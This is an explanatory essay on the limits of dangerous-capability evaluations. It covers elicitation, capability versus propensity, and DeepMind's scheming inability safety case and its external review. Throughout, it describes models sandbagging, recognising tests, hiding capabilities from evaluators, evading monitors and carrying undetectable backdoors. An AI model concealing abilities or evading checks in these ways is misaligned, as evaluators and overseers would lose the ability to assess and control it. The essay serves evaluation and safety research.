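# What dangerous-capability evaluations can show about a capability they do not find

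## What it means to test for a capability and find nothing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, as do government institutes and independent testing groups. Many tests do not find the capability or behaviour that the testers looked for. This outcome, called a null result, is harder to interpret than a positive one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into networks, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it and not have shown it. What testers can claim to know after such a failure depends partly on statistics, partly on how AI models work, and partly on what counts as knowledge.

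According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, an impressive capability becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. How much it weakens the constraint depends partly on who is trying to cause the harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges but may help a state that has them a good deal. The effect also depends on which step is tested, so tests of how much AI helps beginners in virology can give a positive result at one step and a null result at another. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A trial that put 153 beginners in a real laboratory, with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect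 on whether they completed the work.

### How the tests work and what hangs on them

Evaluations in the narrow sense are standardised. Testers fix the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, and a program often does the marking. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries. They try to get harmful help from the model by any means they can think of, following up whatever looks promising.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes both kinds. The two names refer to a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside testers for others, including the independent group METR. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated tasks about acquiring a pathogen, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On a task about designing DNA fragments that evade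 screening by gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The red-teamers, specialists in biology and chemical defence, developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. If Anthropic had hired only the third chemist, its chemistry red-teaming would have produced a null result.

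The biochemist Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking, for every such result, what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can rescue a failed experiment. Failures need the same care, as the DNA task illustrates. Anthropic intends to retire it because it doubts that the scores track whether the designs would work in a living cell, and it concedes that the marking may reject some valid approaches. A result of one pathogen out of ten therefore shows how the designs fared under that marking scheme, and is only indirect evidence about biological weapons.

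Thresholds link evaluation results to decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, lists capability levels that call for stronger protections. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the few specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated its September model as having reached CB-1 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. The company released the general version with the same biological safeguards as the model's predecessor.

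Developers sometimes act because they cannot rule out a capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. By 3 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and released it with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Anthropic had gone further in April, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large jump in capabilities.

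When a developer finds that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it can leave out some safeguards. That finding need not rest on a full set of tests. Anthropic (2026) ran only automated tests for biology on its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and based its conclusion that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold largely on the fact that more capable models also fall short. The company then released Haiku 5.5 without the broader restrictions on biological research that it applies to its larger Claude Opus 5.5. If the inference is wrong, Haiku 5.5 lacks restrictions it needs.

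### Capability and propensity

All of this concerns capability, or what a model can do. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, which needs to be measured separately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction, and its examples of propensities include risk aversion and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that researchers increasingly treat a capability as an underlying trait and compare it with the difficulty of a task, but still measure most propensities as a simple average of how often something happens.

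A model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe has a low propensity to supply one, but it may still be able to. Because a clever prompt or a little extra training can undo the refusals, testers who worry about misuse try to get past them. They use prompting, tools, repeated attempts and training to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

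*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A pianist on a train still has the ability to play the piano. An old philosophical account of ability says that people can do something if they would do it were they to try. This account needs some changes to fit a language model, because it is unclear what trying would mean for a model. In the revised account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions (a way of prompting it, a set of tools, a way of sampling its answers), its output reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is aimed at the task. Testers can check the aim by changing the prompt. If a model is really adding two numbers, changing one of the numbers should change its answer, and changing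 the wording should not.

On this account, testers interpreting a null result should count only the model's attempts at the task, because refusals and answers to some other question provide no evidence about its ability. If few attempts remain, the testers have learned little, however many prompts they sent. Saying that a model lacks a capability means that there are no conditions under which it would reliably succeed when it tried, and that claim covers a very large number of conditions that nobody has tested.

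The account runs into a problem if safety training ever works perfectly. Suppose that no prompt could get a certain model to attempt the synthesis of a nerve agent. The model might still succeed if it tried, and then on this account it has a capability that nobody could use. One amendment is to require that the model could in practice produce the successful behaviour. This seems right for a release decision, at least while outsiders cannot retrain the model. It is also unclear how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability. One success in a thousand attempts at chess problems looks like a fluke, and no one would call it an ability, but a model that produces one usable pathogen design in a thousand attempts could still be dangerous.

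### Three readings of "the model lacks the capability"

Suppose a developer announces that its model lacks the capability to design a new pathogen. On the strictest reading, this means that no method of elicitation would bring the capability out, including prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an incapable model this way, and the conditional account is much the same.

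The announcement might instead mean that no attacker has the means to elicit the capability. This is more useful for deciding whether to release the model, since a capability that takes a government's computing budget to unlock will not help a lone extremist. But the claim now depends on facts about attackers: how skilled and patient they are, and whether they can retrain the model, as anyone with the hardware can once a developer has published its weights. It can also become false without any change to the model, if someone publishes a better elicitation technique. Testers can support the claim only if their own efforts match the attackers'. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on this, and gave half marks to a framework in which the developer promised prompt engineering, extra training and tool use but tied none of these to an estimate of what attackers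 would do.

Or the developer might mean that the dangerous output appears less often than a stated rate, such as once in 10,000 prompts. A rate makes sense only for a given population of prompts, and ordinary customers' prompts differ greatly from a determined attacker's. So the claim about frequency can be true while both of the others are false. A model might never produce the dangerous output in a year of ordinary use, yet produce it every time for someone who has found the right prompt. A rate of once in 1,000 tries is a small obstacle to someone who can ask 10,000 times and recognise a good answer, but a larger one to a novice who can't tell a good answer from the 999 or so useless ones.

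Testers who report only that a model "cannot" do something leave open whether it could if elicited differently. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim describes a testing configuration if it leaves out how testers tried to elicit the capability.

### Three ways for a capability to stay hidden

A test can miss a capability that appears on only a few inputs. Even if the testers prompt the model in the right way and it does not deliberately underperform, the test may not include a prompt that triggers the capability. Trying more prompts of the same kind can solve this, but it may take a great many.

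Running more prompts of the same kind will not reveal a capability that needs better elicitation than the testers used. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of GPT-4, which looked incapable of playing Minecraft until researchers connected it to the game through suitable software. Google's Gemini could translate Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers, once researchers had put a grammar book and a dictionary into its prompt. It is debatable whether the books revealed an ability to learn a language from its grammar or supplied the ability to translate this one. The difference hardly matters for a release decision if attackers can get the books too.

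The remaining possibility is that the model is sandbagging, which means concealing its ability by deliberately performing below it. CeSIA describes an experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did badly at arithmetic when they had reason to expect that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. The researchers had given the models that reason, so the experiment shows that models could sandbag but not how often they do so unprompted. To sandbag only during tests, a model must also recognise a test, and some do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being evaluated that Apollo no longer considered its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning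 whether it behaves as its developers intend. Concealment is the most difficult of the three problems because it can make every prompt in a test fail to reveal the capability. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but that is also a null result.

### Being right and knowing it

An evaluator can correctly believe that a capability is absent without knowing that it is. Someone who calls a coin toss correctly on a hunch has a true belief but not knowledge, and even a true belief held for a good reason can fall short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) retells a story from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage of water, walk to the spot and find real water there under a rock. They had a reason for their belief, but it was true only by luck. Similarly,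 suppose a tester's software has a fault that makes it log every answer as harmless, and she has no cause to suspect it. If she tests a model that happens to be harmless, she has a reason to believe her report, but it is true only by luck.

Philosophers often describe this kind of luck using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is nearer the less it differs from the actual world. A near world can still be improbable. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million will almost certainly lose, but it would have won if a few balls had dropped differently. In some possible world, the tester's model is dangerous and she files the same report. Philosophers disagree about how this affects her claim to know that the model lacks the capability. Under the sensitivity condition, she knows this only if her test would have found the capability had it been there.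 The safety condition (which has nothing to do with whether a model is safe to deploy) requires only that she could not easily have been wrong.

### An evaluator with 520 clean prompts

A hypothetical case lets us compare answers. An evaluator sends a model 520 independent test prompts and gets no dangerous output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a benchmark of this size for its own calculations. If the model had the capability, it would show it on 1 prompt in 1,000. Before testing, the evaluator gave a 1% chance that the model had it. The model does not have it, but the evaluator cannot look this up.

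This case is simpler than a real evaluation. It assumes that the capability, if present, would show at a fixed rate on prompts just like these, so the evaluator has to account for rarity but can ignore poor elicitation and concealment. It also allows only two possibilities, a rate of 1 in 1,000 or no capability at all, while a real evaluator would have to consider a whole range of rates. The starting probability of 1% has to come from something other than the 520 prompts, perhaps the record of earlier and weaker models, and a colleague who started at 30% would see the same 520 harmless answers.

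## The view that failed tests never show a capability is absent

One answer to this case is that the evaluator does not know the capability is absent, and would not know it after any number of further harmless answers. On this view, evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound.

A mild version of the view is close to standard among researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. The word "yet" suggests that better tests might be sufficient. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an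 AI safety organisation, disagree. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that more thorough testing cannot remove the limit as long as evaluators infer capabilities from observed behaviour.

### Why a failure counts for less than a success

The argument for this view starts from successes, which prove that the model has an ability the developer must then guard against. A success is less certain evidence about other tasks. A model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But real networks are not a sample from that set, and a real attacker may get much more out of the model than the testers did.

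Whether a model fails a test depends on how the testers try to elicit the capability. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google researchers then gave it new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

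A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task with the prompt, tools and number of tries it was given. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, testers would have to know that nothing else would have worked. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out the best a model can do. Testers cannot try, or even list, all the other options, which include different prompts and tools, further training, and techniques that nobody has invented yet.

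Testing the parts of a task separately does not solve this problem. A model can learn from material in its prompt, as Gemini did with the Kalamang grammar, so a model that narrowly fails at every part might still learn what it lacks while working on the whole task. Testers must also think of a capability before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people miss.

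Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is absent. But they concede that if the worry is misuse, only capabilities that people can elicit matter, so evaluators who are better at elicitation than any attacker could in principle assess the risk. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and evaluators may never match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this standard.

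The concession applies only to the claim that no attacker has the means to elicit a capability, not to the stricter claim that no method would elicit it. The stricter claim matters if the model itself might act against its developers, because it could use abilities that no evaluator had found. Extra training can overcome some sandbagging, but people cannot write training examples of a kind of cyberattack that no human has discovered.

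### A limit set by the evaluator

Barnett and Thiergart attribute the problem to the difficulty of drawing out a capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, attributes it to what the evaluator can perceive, and reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical proof. Mahran describes both the evaluator and the examinee (here, the AI model) by which inputs each can tell apart. For instance, an evaluator who checks only final answers cannot tell a sound derivation from a flawed one that ends in the same number. Grouping together the inputs that an agent cannot tell apart gives a partition, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one group. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on which group the input belongs to.

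Suppose the examinee can tell apart any two inputs that its evaluator can tell apart, and perhaps others. Write *a(s)* for what the evaluator perceives on input *s*, and *b(s)* for what the examinee perceives. Then *b(s)* contains enough information to work out *a(s)*, so some rule *h* gives *a(s) = h(b(s))*. Any agent that perceives only what the evaluator perceives must reply with *r(a(s))* for some rule *r*. The examinee can match that agent's reply on every input by replying with *r(h(b(s)))*.

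The examinee can therefore pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable answer. It can also answer exactly like an agent that perceives no more than the evaluator does. But if two questions look the same to a less discerning examinee and have no correct answer in common, it will get at least one wrong.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only final answers sends out a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer. An examinee that can read the reasoning and one that cannot may both reply to every solution with a valid one that has the same final answer, so the judge cannot tell them apart. An examinee that misreads 8 as 3, however, must fail on at least one solution. Suppose the judge now also checks that the reply's reasoning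 is valid when the solution's is valid and flawed when it is flawed. An examinee that wants to do well can now show that it reads reasoning, but one that is hiding this ability can keep giving its old replies and fail on every flawed solution, just like the examinee that cannot read the reasoning.

Mahran proves that a model can copy the replies of any agent that draws only distinctions that the model also draws. If the copy is exact, no evaluator who looks only at replies can tell the model from the agent. To set an upper bound on the model's capability, the evaluator must therefore assume that the model cooperates. Mahran defines a cooperative model as one that passes whenever the distinctions it draws allow it to, so it must both know how the evaluator perceives things and be willing to pass. If the model is cooperative, a failure shows that it misses some distinction that the evaluator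 draws.

Mahran applies this to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inferring inability from behaviour alone in a safety case requires assuming that the system cooperated with the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of one such case from Google DeepMind, likewise treats the test results as lower bounds on the model's capability, because the model might have been sandbagging.

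The theorem concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which a model needs for a task but which does not guarantee success. A program that copies its input, for example, can tell all inputs apart but do nothing else. The theorem does not show that a real model could work out the required replies, or that it would give them if it could. It also applies only to a fixed model, so testers who retrain a model or add noise to its weights may expose what testing the unchanged model could not.

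A model that imitates a weaker one on every possible input is exactly as harmless as the weaker one. It becomes dangerous only if it stops imitating it on some input. Mahran's results also hold for a restricted range of inputs, so the model to worry about is one that imitates a weaker model on everything the testers send and behaves differently on other inputs.

### Two imaginary models

Imagine a model that is fully able to help design weapons, but passes any test input it recognises to a hidden component that runs only during tests and gives harmless, incompetent answers. Every evaluation of this model ends in a null result. Now imagine a model that is only a look-up table with an expert answer to each test question. It passes every evaluation but cannot help anyone with anything else.

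Neither of these resembles a real language model, but they show what evaluators take for granted. To infer from test results how a model will do on other inputs, an evaluator must assume that the model handles those inputs in much the same way. This applies equally to positive and null results.

This weakens Barnett and Thiergart's contrast between success and failure. A test result is conclusive only about the task the model completed or the attempt that failed, and evaluators need a further assumption to generalise from either. Some of the contrast survives, because the assumption behind a positive result is easier to check. A tester can expose the look-up table just by writing a new question, since the table has no answer to a question its builder never saw. But a new question may not expose the hidden component, because a model can recognise a question as a test without having seen it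 before.

### Behaviour planted to escape inspection

Cryptographers have proved that a hidden mechanism of roughly this kind can go undetected when a model is inspected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It shows how a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by altering an application very slightly.

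If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For two simple kinds of network, those that use random Fourier features and random networks with a single hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the full network and its training data. These stronger results assume that certain problems involving lattices and finding faint structure in random data are hard to solve. All the results assume a malicious trainer and an inspector with limited computing time.

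Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a related proof about safety tests. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. If such functions exist, a model could behave unsafely on every input it receives in use, while an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs does barely better than guessing whether the model is safe. The proof also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the function. Srivastava regards examining a model's internals as a way around this limit, but Goldwasser and colleagues' result on simple networks shows that this can fail too.

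How the trainer plants the behaviour also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on training examples. A procedure that teaches a model the trigger rule from labelled examples is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it. This does not help a defender who has no examples and wants to know whether a trigger exists.

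These proofs show that inspection can fail when someone has built a model to defeat it, but not that ordinary training ever produces a capability hidden this well.

### From "not proved" to "not known"

The lower-bound view is right that a list of failed tests, however long, does not logically imply that a capability is absent, because the next attempt could still succeed. But the same is true of most of what people learn from experience. According to *Epistemic Fallibilism*, a philosophy chapter, even the strongest inductive justification gives no assurance of truth. A chemist cannot deduce from past samples that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity, but hardly anyone would deny that the chemist knows it will.

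Getting from "not proved" to "not known" requires the further premise that people know something only if their evidence rules out every possibility of error. Philosophers call this infallibilism. Descartes is its best-known historical representative, and some philosophers still defend versions of it, but most do not accept it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005) reports that most epistemologists think no belief is ever conclusively justified, and that they tend not to be sceptics about knowledge.

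Infallibilism would not support the lower-bound view anyway. An evaluator who cannot rule out a hidden component also cannot rule out that the model's successes came from a look-up table or were logged by mistake. By this standard, she would know neither what the model can do nor what it cannot do.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim is about the strength of the evidence, so it does not rely on infallibilism. It depends on the empirical premise that a model with the capability would often fail the test anyway. The probability of such a failure is the test's miss rate, which varies between tests. It was evidently high for the original buffer-overflow test (although 5% is a low score, not a null result). It may be much lower when testers use good scaffolding, many attempts and a version of the model that does not refuse. The famous examples of poor elicitation are also likely to be a biased sample,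 since a null result that someone later overturns attracts more attention than one that stands.

The claim that failed tests never show absence is also too strong if taken literally. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could not plan the production of a pathogen, and it would be strange to say that nobody knows this because nobody has searched the space of prompts. A defender of the view can reply that the knowledge comes from more than failed tests, since GPT-2 was small and did badly at much easier tasks. That seems right, and Barnett and Thiergart's phrase "on its own" allows for it. But evaluators of current models also have evidence besides failed tests. The disagreement is then about how much that evidence adds, which may differ between models.

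On this view, the hypothetical evaluator does not know that the capability is absent after 520 harmless answers, and she still would not know after five million, even though a capability that shows on 1 prompt in 1,000 would almost certainly have appeared by then. Defenders of the view can reply that they doubt the 1 in 1,000 rate, because a real capability might need better elicitation or might be concealed. This doubt is reasonable, but it is about whether the assumptions of the case hold for a given model, and evaluators can look for evidence on that.

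Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an untested possibility as an established fact. It is less useful to a developer who wants to leave out a safeguard on the grounds that the capability is absent, because that developer needs a positive reason to believe it is absent.

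## The view that inability can be argued from tasks a model fails

A model's failure at an easier task can be a reason to think it lacks a dangerous capability, as it is for GPT-2. Developers apply the same reasoning to current models when they argue that a model is safe to deploy because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever its aims. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

### The steps of the argument

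A developer first names a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. It then works out how a model could cause that harm and looks for a capability that every route requires. Next, it writes proxy tasks, which are smaller, safer tasks that any model with the capability should be able to do. If the model fails them despite serious elicitation, the developer infers that it lacks the capability and therefore cannot cause the harm.

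If causing the harm requires capability C, and any model with C can do proxy task P, then a model that cannot do P cannot cause the harm. This argument is valid, but it only helps if the proxy is easy enough that every model with C can do it. Not knowing how the knight moves shows that someone cannot play chess, while losing to a grandmaster does not. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company's multiple-choice biology questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer them is less likely to be able to cause it.

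Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the argument to scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors, where the bar means "given that":

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes harm | will scheme)

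They doubt that anyone can yet put reliable numbers on these factors, but the formula shows where an argument can apply. A developer can argue that the model is unable to scheme, or that a scheming model would be too weak to cause serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. If either claim is true, the whole product is small. The middle factor is a propensity, and Balesni and colleagues think the science of measuring propensities is too immature to be the core of a safety case. Inability arguments are appealing largely because a developer who can show that a model is unable to cause harm does not have to show that its aims are good.

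### What has to be true for the argument to work

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind such arguments. For a model that already exists, there are three:

- **The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.** This fails if, for example, they test whether a model could deliberately sabotage a company's software but overlook the engineer who gives a careless model too much access.
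- **A model must be able to do the proxy task in order to cause the harm.** This fails if there is another way. A model may be unable to find the password to a restricted system, but that does not matter if an employee has left the password in its prompt.
- **The evaluators have elicited what the model can do.** GPT-4 Turbo's low score on buffer overflows, before Google's researchers improved its scaffolding, is an example of this failing.

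Barnett and Thiergart are again more hopeful about misuse, where they think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions. They do not see how anyone could currently justify the ones about proxies and elicitation for a model acting on its own.

Developers also use one round of tests to draw conclusions about later models. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets "alert thresholds" below its dangerous levels, to warn it if a model might reach one before the next full assessment. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of this kind. Three of them extend the assumptions above to models that do not exist yet. The others concern the warning signs, or precursor capabilities, that developers watch for:

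- **The precursor really does have to come first.** Basic programming probably has to come before writing elaborate malicious code. But a developer who watches for skill at tricking employees could miss a model that breaks into networks purely by finding software flaws.
- **The gap between the precursor and the danger is long enough to notice.** This fails if one new model acquires both.
- **The developer tracks everything that improves models.** A developer who counts only computing power will miss the effect of better training data.
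- **The developer can turn this information into accurate forecasts.** A new training method could make a forecast wrong even if it extrapolated past progress correctly.

Google's cybersecurity tests show how quickly newer models can solve tasks that earlier ones failed. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's main set, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google had already prepared 13 harder challenges, each simulating an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model remained below the critical level.

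This conclusion may be right, but failing the new challenges is weaker evidence for it than failing the old ones would have been. Google defines the critical level by how much a model helps human attackers, and a model that can do most of the steps might help an attacker a great deal without being able to complete an attack alone. Google made a similar point about an older set of tests in its Deep Think model card, saying that tests of autonomous attacks could not rule out significant help to people. Developers who rely on inability arguments will keep facing this problem. Failure at an easy proxy is good evidence of inability, but models stop failing the easy proxies as they improve, and a model that fails only a hard one may still be capable of more harm.

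Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Since they think some of these assumptions cannot currently be justified for models acting autonomously, their rule would probably stop much current work. A developer could accept their list of assumptions and still reject the rule, arguing that weaker evidence is enough when the risk is small or other safeguards exist.

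### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming while Google uses it internally. They considered harm from a model sabotaging code or research, or manipulating the company's decisions.

The argument's first premise is that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm in these ways. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and the model would need to be as good at this as the most skilled humans, because it would be under oversight similar to the ordinary kind that has supposedly stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their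 companies. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities, because it did badly on proxy tasks.

Eleven tasks tested situational awareness and five tested stealth. In a typical awareness task, a setting limits how much the model can write at once, and the model can finish its work only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In the stealth tasks, the model must pursue an objective without arousing suspicion. These tasks include hiding evidence of an action, getting past an automated monitor, breaking workplace rules despite occasional checks, and influencing a person's decision.

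Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each task, with software that prompted it to reason and reflect. The model failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness tasks. Its best result on the other three was a 42% success rate, on a task that required it to give itself access to more tools. Its success rate was low on three of the five stealth tasks. On the other two, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, which was similar to human performance.

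Because severe harm is meant to require both capabilities, the argument needs only one of the two findings to be right. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that both findings were wrong would be 1%. But the errors could have the same cause. A model that was sandbagging or had poor scaffolding would do badly on both sets of tasks. In the worst case, the chance that both findings were wrong would still be 10%.

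Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks might be too hard or too specific, that the human scores they had for comparison were few and noisy, and that sandbagging or better scaffolding might make the results misleading. They also noted that companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees, and that a model might work too fast for its overseers or write code too advanced for them to understand. They still expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months.

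### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Six outside reviewers examined the argument, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They tried to find flaws in the argument, as reviewers in other safety-critical industries do, and praised its clarity and Google's decision to publish the tests. Google clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft of the findings.

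The reviewers first disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

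The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses fell short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, while Google's argument is about deliberate sabotage. Google could therefore narrow its claim and say only that ordinary oversight stops people who intend severe harm. But if an innocent mistake can get past the controls, sabotage that looks like one might too, and producing it need not take exceptional skill.

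The reviewers also pointed out that a model with little situational awareness may learn what it needs in deployment, from its prompt, stored notes or documents it retrieves. They would therefore have preferred Google to show that the model lacks both capabilities. They were also unsure whether this was an inability argument, since the amount of stealth a model needs depends on how well people oversee it. If Google's oversight got worse, the same model could become dangerous without gaining a new ability.

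### What the failed tasks support

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They rated the support on a scale that included strong, moderate and weak, and avoided numbers, which they thought would be highly subjective. They considered whether the tasks measure the right capability (proxy validity), whether the model clearly did badly on them (benchmark performance), and whether the results carry over to real use (transfer).

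| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer to deployment | Weak | Weak |

The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these capabilities on Google's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment, which is the one that matters for safety. The reasons behind these ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves, which are the judgements of two members of the team. Those two said that the exercise had forced them to examine the evidence closely but that the ratings were not directly useful.

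One reason is that the tasks provided less evidence than you would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks are variations on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. The stealth tasks varied more, but the reviewers thought only two of them, on hiding evidence and getting past a monitor, provided much support for Google's claim.

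The other reason is that a model can have the capability and still fail these tasks. The task about breaking workplace rules also requires planning, exploration and a sense of risk, and a model that is bad at any of these could fail it however stealthy it was. A model might understand its situation but fail an awareness task because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. Or it might lack awareness in a single test session but develop it over weeks of work if it had a memory.

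Some of these rival explanations weaken Google's conclusion more than others. If Gemini 2.5 Pro failed because it plans badly, the task reveals little about stealth. But sabotaging a large company also takes planning, so the failure is still some evidence that the model could not do that. This protection may not last, because developers are trying hard to make models better at planning. Memory is a more immediate problem, because a deployed system may already have the memory that the tests left out.

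*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors ask which assumptions rule out alternative interpretations of a measurement. It adds that people are sometimes justified in acting before they have identified a single explanation. That seems right here, because Google does not need to know why its model fails as long as every plausible explanation implies that the deployed model would fail too. The reviewers object that some plausible explanations do not imply this.

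### Later models

In August 2025, Google published results from the same tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model with stronger reasoning. Deep Think solved three of the eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. Google left out the fifth stealth task because earlier models could already solve it, and assumed that Deep Think could too. Deep Think matched human performance on breaking workplace rules and came close to it on hiding evidence, one of the two tasks the reviewers considered most informative. Google judged that the model was still below the dangerous level, but within about three months some of the best evidence for that judgement had weakened.

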